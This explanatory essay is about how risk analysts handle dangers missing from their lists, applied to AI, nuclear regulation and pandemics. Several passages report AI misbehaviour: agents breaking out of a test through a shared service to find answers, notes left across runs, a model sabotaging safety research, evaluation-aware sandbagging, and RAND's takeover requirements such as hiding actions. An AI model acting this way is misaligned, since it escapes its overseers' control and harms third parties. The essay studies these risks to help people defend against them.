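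In the comments below the entry, a critic objected that a design which maximises a goal and then subtracts bad solutions looks so clearly doomed that reasonable people won't build it. The reply was that advanced systems will probably end up maximising something over a wide range of options, whatever their designers call it. Nobody programmed OpenAI's agents with a list of penalised actions, but they behaved much as predicted in the entry when they found a second way onto the internet in July 2026. The harm to other companies was a side effect of their search for test answers. The first condition in the thief example is therefore easier to meet than it sounds, because an AI can meet it without aiming for a catastrophe if a catastrophic pathway would help it reach some other goal.

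Arbital suggests listing the kinds of action an AI may take instead of those it may not. Leaving an action off the permitted list makes the system less useful, whereas leaving one off a list of bans makes it less safe. This is an advantage, but a permitted action such as sending an email can still be part of a harmful plan.

### A prize for unusual dangers

In October 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Preparedness to assess catastrophic risks from its models, and invited the public to suggest dangers the team might have missed. The *Preparedness Challenge* asked entrants to imagine they were malicious and had unrestricted access to OpenAI's text, image and speech models, and to describe the most unusual misuse that was still probable and might be catastrophic. The ten best entries would each win $25,000 in credits to use OpenAI's models.

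OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* reports that its contest drew hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages. The team graded them on technical rigour, uniqueness, potential damage and clarity. The published winning topics include setting off a financial crisis in a strategically important country, interfering with patients' medication, finding targets for blackmail and disrupting aircraft by radio. OpenAI says the contest revealed new types of risk but doesn't say which were new to the team.

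About 70% of entrants emphasised the danger that AI could make malicious people more persuasive. The contest announcement had already listed persuasion as one of its four categories. Hundreds of people were asked for something unusual, and most named something already on the list. This suggests that a large crowd may consider far fewer possibilities than its size implies. Capture-recapture would be misleading here, because so much overlap would make the combined list look nearly complete.

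The question also narrowed the search, since every entry had to involve a malicious human. An AI that breaks out of a test to find the answers wouldn't have qualified, and neither would emergent misalignment, which is an effect of training that the trainers didn't intend.

The contest was part of a wider process. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed four categories of risk to track: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It called this list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and committed the company to searching continually for "unknown unknowns", partly by following research and watching for misuse.

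OpenAI replaced that framework in April 2025 and now gives priority to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Nobody can measure a risk they haven't identified, so these criteria don't help find one. The new framework also added "research categories" for less developed concerns, such as models that deliberately underperform, but someone has to name a concern before it can go into a category.

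OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework in the 2025 version, leaving it to other policies. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the company's reasons unconvincing. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. A company can evidently drop a category from one list and restore it in another within about a year, without anyone discovering a new pathway.

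*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that another new version of the Preparedness Framework was on the way. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that ran the original search, which the company disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

In the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, the team's head at the time argued that even clever people in a room will never think of some of these risks. He thought companies would discover them by releasing models carefully and watching what people do with them. This approach makes every user part of the search, and has probably found many kinds of misuse that no panel would have listed. But it can't find a pathway that opens before release, as the one to Hugging Face did.

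### Three ways to end humanity

In 2025, the American research organisation RAND tried a more focused search, which team leader Michael Vermeer describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. One convincing scenario would disprove it. They studied whether an AI could succeed in causing extinction and left aside whether it would try.

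The team examined three threats that people already consider existential.

| Threat | Main obstacle to extinction | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Even 12,000 warheads could not reach everyone or ruin all farmland | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Engineered pathogens | Isolated communities would survive | Could not rule it out |
| Powerful greenhouse gases | Someone would have to make them in vast amounts, unnoticed | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

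The standard was demanding, as the middle row shows. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the full report, which calls the greenhouse gas scenario "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". So three sceptical people looked at three threats and could dismiss only one. RAND had chosen threats reputed to be dangerous, so other fields may well contain fewer pathways to extinction, but the study provides no evidence about them. It also examined the threats mainly one at a time, although the report acknowledges that a capable adversary might combine them. For example, a less lethal pathogen could still lead to extinction if something else killed the survivors.

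The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for more attention to such risks, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three fields. One reader replied that the critics should describe a strategy RAND had missed. This resembles the dispute over WASH-1400, in which the critics could not name the missing pathways and the defenders could not show that there were none. Someone deciding what to guard against can reasonably ask for an example, but the critics' failure to provide one is only weak evidence that none exists.

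The critique's other, stronger objection is that people who seize power seldom kill everyone, and that an AI with lasting control could cause extinction later by any means it chose. It cites the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after a bombing in Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. That number leaves out the army that had already invaded, so it is a poor guide to how much force a takeover needs. But the choice of top event clearly matters, because RAND looked only for ways to kill everyone directly and so left out pathways that go through a loss of control first.

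### STPA applied to an AI developer

STPA offers a way to search for missing pathways without guessing an AI's plan. It examines who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. At a company testing AI agents, the people giving orders include the staff who start tests and the security staff who can stop them. Four of their orders might produce the following entries.

| Order | When it would be dangerous | Possible cause |
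|---|---|---|
| Start a test | Before anyone is monitoring it | The monitoring system covers only other kinds of work |
| Connect the test to a shared service | At any time, if the test should be isolated | Nobody thinks of the service as a way out |
| Stop a test | Too late | One team sees warning signs and another handles security |
| Resume after a repair | Before anyone has looked for similar weaknesses | Staff treat the blocked weakness as the whole problem |

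All four happened in some form before or during the Hugging Face incident. Such entries are easy to write in hindsight, as with the leaking drain.

The table illustrates why this approach suits an agent that chooses its pathway. Only the second row depends on how the agents get out. If nobody is monitoring a test, or a warning doesn't reach the people who can stop it, the company is exposed to every pathway, including unlisted ones.

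The weak point of STPA is its diagram, because AI agents can make connections that the analyst didn't draw. An analyst would have drawn OpenAI's separate test runs as separate boxes with no line between them, because OpenAI intended them to work alone. The agents connected the runs when they began leaving one another notes. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling such systems to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. An STPA team could ask what new connections the agents might make, but answering that takes the same imagination as listing pathways.

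### AI systems as searchers

AI systems can find some pathways that people have missed, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. That September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that, given the right tools and access, the company's Astra model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

Software flaws are well suited to search because the searcher can run an attack and see whether it works. No such test exists for a financial crisis or a gradual loss of control. An AI model could write thousands of such scenarios in an afternoon, but someone would have to judge them, and experts considered most of the scenarios produced by older HAZOP programs wrong or useless.

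When an agent chooses among pathways, a good searcher has to find nearly all of those the agent can find. Suppose there are ten pathways, and the searcher and the agent each have an 80% chance of finding any one of them. If their findings are independent, the chance that the agent knows a given pathway and the searcher has missed it is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. The chance that this is true of at least one of the ten is

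1 − 0.84¹⁰ = 83%.

A searcher that finds 95% of pathways would lower this to 34%, which is still high.

The result is quite different if the searcher and the agent have the same blind spots. If the searcher finds exactly the pathways that the agent would find, the agent has none left to use. Shared blind spots are a problem when two teams estimate how many accidents they have both missed, but here they help the defender. This is a good argument for using a copy of a model to search for the pathways that the model might take. Using a copy also addresses Brown and Cox's complaint, because the defender would know roughly what the attacker knows.

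The copy has to search as hard as the agent would and report what it finds. A model with harmful goals might do neither. One Anthropic model, for example, tried to sabotage safety research. The copy also becomes less useful once the company has trained a more capable successor, which may find pathways that the copy couldn't. And knowing what one model would do doesn't protect against accidents or people using a different model.

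Companies can bring in outside searchers who don't share their assumptions. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring. A public contest to find flaws in an OpenAI model that anyone can download drew more than 600 submissions, according to *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, an account by ndurner, a participant. One team used measurements of the model's internal activity to explain a weakness, and found the same weakness in another OpenAI model.

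### Tests that a model recognises

Any search that works by testing assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere, but a model that recognises a test might behave differently. The contest results that ndurner presented included "evaluation-aware sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms because it detects an evaluation.

Suppose a model goes through 3,000 tests without misbehaving. If the tests are realistic, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour at 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%. If the model recognised 90% of them as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless, only the other 300 provide any evidence, and the bound rises to 1%. If it recognised them all, there is no bound. The people running the tests usually don't know which case applies.

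More realistic tests would help, but the most dangerous pathways are the hardest to test realistically. The UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026 was realistic enough for the model to attack a real software project. A safer imitation might have been easier for the model to recognise as a test.

When a model recognizes that it is being tested, this mainly weakens the inference that a pathway is closed because no test has found it open. If the model misbehaves in a test, people learn of a pathway whether or not it knew that it was being tested. They may overestimate how often the model would follow that pathway if it treated the test as a game, but in the UK case, telling the model that its target was a real person did not reduce the attacks.

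### More pathways, or the same few steps?

Some people doubt that any search can keep up, because AI systems are becoming more capable. The definitions in OpenAI's 2025 framework support this doubt. A "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a "Critical" one could open unprecedented new pathways. Astra was the first model the company placed at the Critical level, for cybersecurity. Jackson and colleagues argue that engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries can specify and bound the ways their systems fail, but that this doesn't hold for general-purpose AI working in open-ended environments.

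The search gets harder when abilities can be combined, because the number of combinations grows faster than the number of abilities. Ten abilities can form 120 different groups of three, and 20 can form 1,140. If a team had checked all 120 groups, and then doubled the number it could check as the abilities doubled, it would cover only 21% of the 1,140. Most combinations are surely harmless, but the team can't tell which ones without examining them.

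The opposing view is that a catastrophe needs certain steps however it comes about. Vermeer's team identified four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the objective of doing so
- control over key physical systems
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions
- the ability to keep running without people

If every pathway needs all four abilities, people can watch for those four instead of listing thousands of combinations. An agent that chooses its pathway can't avoid a step that every pathway shares. OpenAI used similar reasoning in its first framework, where it described its four categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" needed for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision.

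Both lists depend on which scenarios RAND and OpenAI could envision. RAND derived its four requirements from three scenarios, so an unlisted pathway might not need them all. The happiness-seeking AI in Arbital's example never adopts the objective of causing harm. An AI that took control without killing everyone could leave people to run the power stations, so it would not need to survive alone. If OpenAI's set of tripwires was minimal, at least one catastrophe that the company had envisioned would trip only the persuasion wire, which the company removed in 2025. The company may have had good reasons to think such a catastrophe less severe, but then the original set was not minimal.

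Another gap is that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version. An AI with modest hacking skills might not trigger them if it pursued a harmful goal through persuasion and hired help.

The two views are partly compatible, because the number of pathways can grow quickly while the number of shared steps stays small. They differ on whether those steps are necessary or only common. Among the 1,140 groups of three abilities, any one ability appears in 171, or 15%. Denying an AI that ability would block every dangerous combination if all of them required it, but only about 15% if the dangerous combinations were spread evenly across the groups. A search through examples can't show that a step is necessary, because that requires explaining why no pathway could do without it. Physical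 limits can sometimes provide such an explanation, as in RAND's calculation about nuclear warheads. An explanation is harder to find for steps that people might carry out on an AI's behalf.

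## What can be decided when the gap cannot be bounded?

Governments and companies have to decide what to build, license and release even when nobody can say how much risk their models leave out. Nuclear regulators have the most experience making such decisions.

### Margins, layers and monitoring

The owner of an American reactor needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for many changes, such as testing some valves less often. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), or Regulatory Guide 1.174, limits how much a change may add to the calculated risk. The NRC does not normally consider a change that adds more than one core-damage accident per 100,000 reactor-years. If the change adds between one per million and one per 100,000 reactor-years, the owner must also show that the plant's total calculated rate is below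 one per 10,000.

These limits apply to calculated risk, and the NRC concedes that the size of completeness uncertainty is difficult or impossible to determine. It therefore also requires, whatever the calculated risk, that the plant keep enough safety margin and several layers of protection, and that the owner monitor what happens after the change. The NRC could have allowed larger increases in risk, but it chose a stricter policy partly because new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry.

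A safety margin is capacity beyond what designers expect to need, and it covers an unlisted cause only if that cause acts on the quantity they allowed for. If a laboratory expects at most 100 litres of contaminated water a day and builds a tank that holds 200, the tank can also take an extra 50 litres from a source that nobody considered. The extra volume doesn't protect against rust in the tank's floor.

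The difference between the calculated risk and the limit also serves as a margin. Drouin and colleagues explain that NRC staff generally don't audit a risk model when its result is about a tenth of the limit or less. A tenfold difference would leave room for even the largest margin in NASA's table, though the NRC uses it to decide how closely to review an application.

Defence in depth means protecting against an accident with successive layers, so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, note that people have not always used the term consistently. The NRC counts four layers:

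- a robust design that makes trouble unlikely to start
- systems that prevent core damage if it does
- a containment building that holds in radioactive material if the core melts
- protection for the public, such as distance from cities and plans for evacuation

Designers make a nuclear reactor's containment strong enough to withstand a complete break of the largest pipe in the cooling system, whether the cause is corrosion, an earthquake or something nobody has listed. Other safeguards depend much more on how an accident unfolds. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a fire watch, a worker who patrols an area where a fire barrier is faulty. The worker may catch a slow fire in time but can do nothing about a violent electrical arc.

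The laboratory from the earlier examples shows how useful a barrier against consequences can be. Suppose every escape of the virus causes an outbreak unless vaccination around the laboratory stops it, which it does nine times out of ten. The safety officer can pay for the vaccination or a perfect air filter.

| Probability of unlisted pathways | Outbreak risk with neither | With a perfect filter | With vaccination |
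|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 2.68% | 2.19% | 0.27% |
| 10% a year | 11.5% | 11.1% | 1.15% |

Vaccination is a much better choice in both rows, so she can make this decision without knowing the probability of the unlisted pathways. But the remaining risk is four times higher in the second row, so she still can't say whether the laboratory is safe enough to operate.

Monitoring can sometimes replace a prediction. When the NRC relaxes the special requirements for some equipment, there is no agreed way to predict how much more often it will fail. Drouin and colleagues describe a workaround in which the plant's owner assumes that the failure rate rises by some factor, shows that the plant would still be safe at that rate, and then checks that the real increase stays below that factor. If something fails, the owner has to find the cause and consider whether similar equipment has the same problem.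 The NRC also expects owners to introduce a change more slowly when its effects are more uncertain.

All of this relies on equipment deteriorating visibly before it causes an accident, as a pump does when it wears out. A flood may cause an accident without any warning.

### One event, several barriers

The failure rates of safeguards can be multiplied together only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the laboratory adds quarantine to vaccination, and each fails in 10% of escapes. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1% of escapes. But suppose one escape in 20 happens during a long power cut, which spoils the vaccine and shuts down the tests that quarantine depends on. Both then fail in at least 5% of escapes, and adding a third barrier that needs electricity would not bring the rate below 5%.

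| Number of barriers, each failing in 10% of escapes | Outbreaks per 100 escapes if failures are independent | If a power cut defeats every barrier in 5% of escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 5.0 |

With the shared cause, the third barrier achieves almost nothing.

In 2011, a tsunami disabled several safety systems at once at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The earthquake had brought down the power lines, but the reactors shut down as designed. According to Gil's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*, an article for the International Atomic Energy Agency, water then came over the protective walls and flooded the emergency diesel generators, some of the backup batteries and the systems operators used to monitor the reactors. Three reactor cores melted. An extra generator in the same low-lying room would have flooded too.

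According to SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report*, a summary by a British pro-nuclear group, the IAEA still considered defence in depth valid but wanted the layers to be more independent and diverse. Diverse equipment does the same job in different ways, or comes from different manufacturers, so one flaw is less likely to disable all of it. The NRC accepts that complete independence may be impossible. For example, a ruptured steam generator tube lets cooling water leak out of the reactor circuit along a path that can bypass the containment.

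The search for shared causes can also be incomplete. The power cut defeats the laboratory's barriers whether or not the safety officer has thought of it. An attacker could also disable several layers on purpose. Yet according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the NRC's new licensing rules for advanced reactors don't require design features specifically to resist attacks by an enemy of the United States.

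These rules, known as Part 53, do require at least two independent layers. A plant may not rely exclusively on one layer, "no matter how robust", according to the definition republished on the website CustomsMobile. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* objects that this can force designers of inherently safe reactors to add layers that complicate the plant without materially changing the risk. The objection is partly right, because additional equipment can fail in new ways. But a model can only show that a layer makes little difference to the pathways it includes, and the layer is partly meant to protect against pathways the model leaves out.

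The same difficulty affects attempts to simplify regulation. In 2026, the NRC proposed further changes to remove what its chairman called "unnecessary conservatism". Some old requirements surely are unnecessary, but regulators who judge this by calculated risk alone will tend to remove the protection against whatever the calculation omits. But adding protection against unknown pathways has no natural stopping point, since someone can defend any extra layer on the same grounds. The NRC (1999) had already described both sides of this problem. It linked defence in depth to the question "what if we are wrong", and admitted that the traditional approach couldn't quantify how much each component or operator action mattered.

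### Planning for classes of pathogen

In February 2018, the World Health Organization (WHO) added "Disease X" to its list of priority diseases for research, alongside named diseases such as Ebola and Lassa fever. Disease X stands for a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to cause human disease. It resembles an "other" branch without a probability. WHO added it to encourage work that would help against many diseases, such as vaccine methods that can be adapted quickly and plans for clinical trials that can start during an outbreak.

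After reviewing the literature and interviewing more than 120 experts, Adalja, Watson and colleagues (2018) criticised list-based preparedness in *The Characteristics of Pandemic Pathogens*. Existing lists drew heavily on influenza, old biological weapons programmes and recent outbreaks, so they directed attention to pathogens that had already caused concern. The researchers instead asked which traits would let a microbe cause a global catastrophe. The most important were efficient spread between people, especially through the air; spread before symptoms appear or while they are mild; a population without immunity; and the lack of an effective treatment or vaccine. They concluded that the most likely cause was an RNA virus that spreads through the respiratory tract.

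Covid-19 fitted this description less than two years later. It is weaker evidence against lists than it seems, because the WHO's list already included two close relatives of the unlisted virus, SARS and MERS, and work on these relatives proved very useful. Researchers had learned to stabilise the spike protein of the MERS virus for use in vaccines, and they applied the same method to the new virus. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the genome.

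The WHO has since made this kind of transfer part of its planning. In 2024, it published a review in which more than 200 scientists assessed 28 families of viruses and a core group of bacteria, covering 1,652 pathogens. For many families, the review lists prototype pathogens, which researchers can study in depth so that their findings apply to undiscovered relatives.

Planning by class leaves fewer gaps than planning by name, but an unlisted threat may fall outside the classes. A class of airborne RNA viruses, for example, would exclude HIV, an RNA virus that does not spread through the air and has killed more than 40 million people. In December 2024, *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (38 scientists in all), warned of a threat outside every known family: bacteria that scientists might one day build from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules.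 Immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and prototypes from existing families would be little help in preparing a vaccine against them.

Physical barriers depend less on biology. A good respirator filters out airborne particles whether they carry influenza, an engineered virus or a mirror bacterium. It is the nearest equivalent to a reactor's containment building, but it doesn't protect against pathogens that spread through food or sex.

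### When an AI lacks a necessary ability

AI developers can try to rule out a whole class of pathways to a catastrophe by showing that their model lacks an ability that every one of them requires. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument. If every pathway does require the same ability and the model does lack it, the model can't cause the catastrophe by any pathway, including those that nobody has listed.

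This is much more ambitious than blocking the pathways on a list such as Anthropic's. The probability that the argument fails is at most

P(some pathway doesn't require the ability) + P(the model has the ability).

Suppose the first premise has a 2% chance of being false and the second a 3% chance, so the argument fails with a probability of at most 5%. Better tests can reduce the 3%, but even perfect tests would leave the 2%, which now includes the completeness uncertainty. This may still be an improvement, because people can sometimes defend a general claim about what a catastrophe requires even when they could never list every way it could happen.

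Inability arguments also expire. Suppose a catastrophe would require an AI to complete, without help, work that takes a skilled person 160 hours, and the current model can manage 40 hours. If this ability doubles at a steady pace,

time left = doubling time × log₂(ability required / current ability).

With a doubling time of six months, the developer has a year. If the tests underestimated the model and it can manage 80 hours, only six months are left. If progress is also twice as fast as expected, the time left falls to three months. Such a speed-up is realistic, since METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. When METR agreed that the risk from those models was low, it relied mainly on their limited capabilities.

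The margin can shrink even if the model doesn't change. A user may give it better tools, other agents may supply a skill it lacks, or a person may do the missing step for it. An inability argument therefore has to cover the model together with the tools, agents and people it might work with.

Staged release can reveal some pathways that nobody has described. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, with the largest last, so that people could look for misuse before each step. The NRC prefers slow introduction for similar reasons. Larger stages can reveal more. If an unlisted pathway causes one serious incident per 100,000 users per month, a month-long trial with 1,000 users has a 1% chance of revealing it, while a trial with 100,000 has a 63% chance.

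A small trial also limits the damage from pathways whose harm grows with the number of users. It offers little protection if a single incident could be catastrophic or if the pathway begins before release. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

External assessors working inside a company can find weaknesses that aren't specific to one pathway, such as the gaps in monitoring and communication that preceded the Hugging Face incident. The findings of OpenAI's four outside groups will depend on what the company lets them see, and a finding reduces risk only if someone with authority over the work acts on it.

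### Does incompleteness favour any option?

All these measures have drawbacks, so people also have to decide whether to go ahead at all. Kaplan and Garrick argued that incompleteness can't help with this choice, because it limits the analysis of every option. They also argued that a rational person accepts a risk only for the benefits that come with it, and only if no other option offers the same benefits with less risk.

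They were right that people have to compare options, but the missing risks don't necessarily cancel out. For small risks, the difference between options A and B is approximately

(known risk of A − known risk of B) + (missing risk of A − missing risk of B).

The second bracket is zero only if both analyses miss the same amount. Kaplan and Garrick's account of risk gives a reason to doubt that they do. They describe a man in Los Angeles who would have said that reaching into his mailbox was safe, although someone had put a rattlesnake in it. Anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. They concluded that risk depends on what the observer knows. People know less about unfamiliar technologies, so they have probably identified fewer of the hazards.

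Suppose a government can keep an old laboratory with a known risk of 1% a year or replace it with an automated one with a known risk of 0.5%. After decades of experience, analysts believe that their model of the old laboratory covers 90% of its risk, which gives a total of about 1.11%. The new laboratory is safer only if its model covers more than 45% of its risk (0.5/1.11).

| Completeness factor of the new laboratory | Its total risk | Safer option |
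|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.56% | New |
| 0.45 | 1.11% | Equal |
| 0.25 | 2% | Old |

The government only has to judge whether the new model covers more than 45% of the total risk. This is easier than estimating the missing risk exactly, but still hard for a technology without a record.

The NRC also treats unfamiliar technologies differently from familiar ones. It lists a lack of operating experience with new technologies among the uncertainties that defence in depth is meant to compensate for.

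A familiar technology can still be the more dangerous one, though. Our World in Data, a research website, estimates that coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, including the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. Nuclear power's death rate would have to be about 800 times this estimate to equal coal's. The known difference is so large that the ranking would probably hold even if the analysis of nuclear accidents were very incomplete.

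### Precaution and its critics

The precautionary principle gives extra weight to dangers that nobody can yet measure. In the version that governments adopted at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions require whoever proposes a new technology to show that it is safe, which no one can do completely if safety includes the absence of unlisted pathways to harm.

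In *The Precautionary Principle*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) apply the strong version of the principle only to "ruin", meaning harm that can spread everywhere and can't be undone. They argue that cost-benefit analysis fails here because small risks of ruin add up. A 0.1% risk each year becomes a 63% risk over 1,000 years. They include genetically modified crops but exclude nuclear power, at least on a small scale, because they expect the harm from an accident to stay local. On their reasoning, a plausible unlisted pathway from AI to human extinction would justify stopping AI development, even if nobody could estimate the pathway's probability.

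Sunstein (2005), in *Laws of Fear*, replies that the strong principle forbids every option, because doing nothing has risks as well. After the Fukushima accident, for example, Japan shut down its other reactors and imported more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated that people then used less heating, and that more died from the cold as a result than from the accident itself. Sunstein still accepts a narrower form of precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that people also consider the downsides of the precautions.

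For AI, the disagreement is partly about which option is less familiar. Supporters of a pause can argue that people have long lived without more capable AI, so they have probably found more of the dangers of living without it. Critics can reply that nobody has ever enforced a pause on a technology this valuable, and that a pause could create unlisted pathways to harm, for example if development moved to places with weaker oversight. They can add that a pause would delay any medical advances that AI might bring.

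Some options are easier to reverse than others. A company that holds back a model can release it next year, but it can't undo a catastrophe caused by the release. This favours waiting if the company learns something in the meantime, such as whether a safeguard works or whether outside assessors find a pathway it missed. If it learns nothing, it will face the same choice a year later with the same gap in its knowledge.
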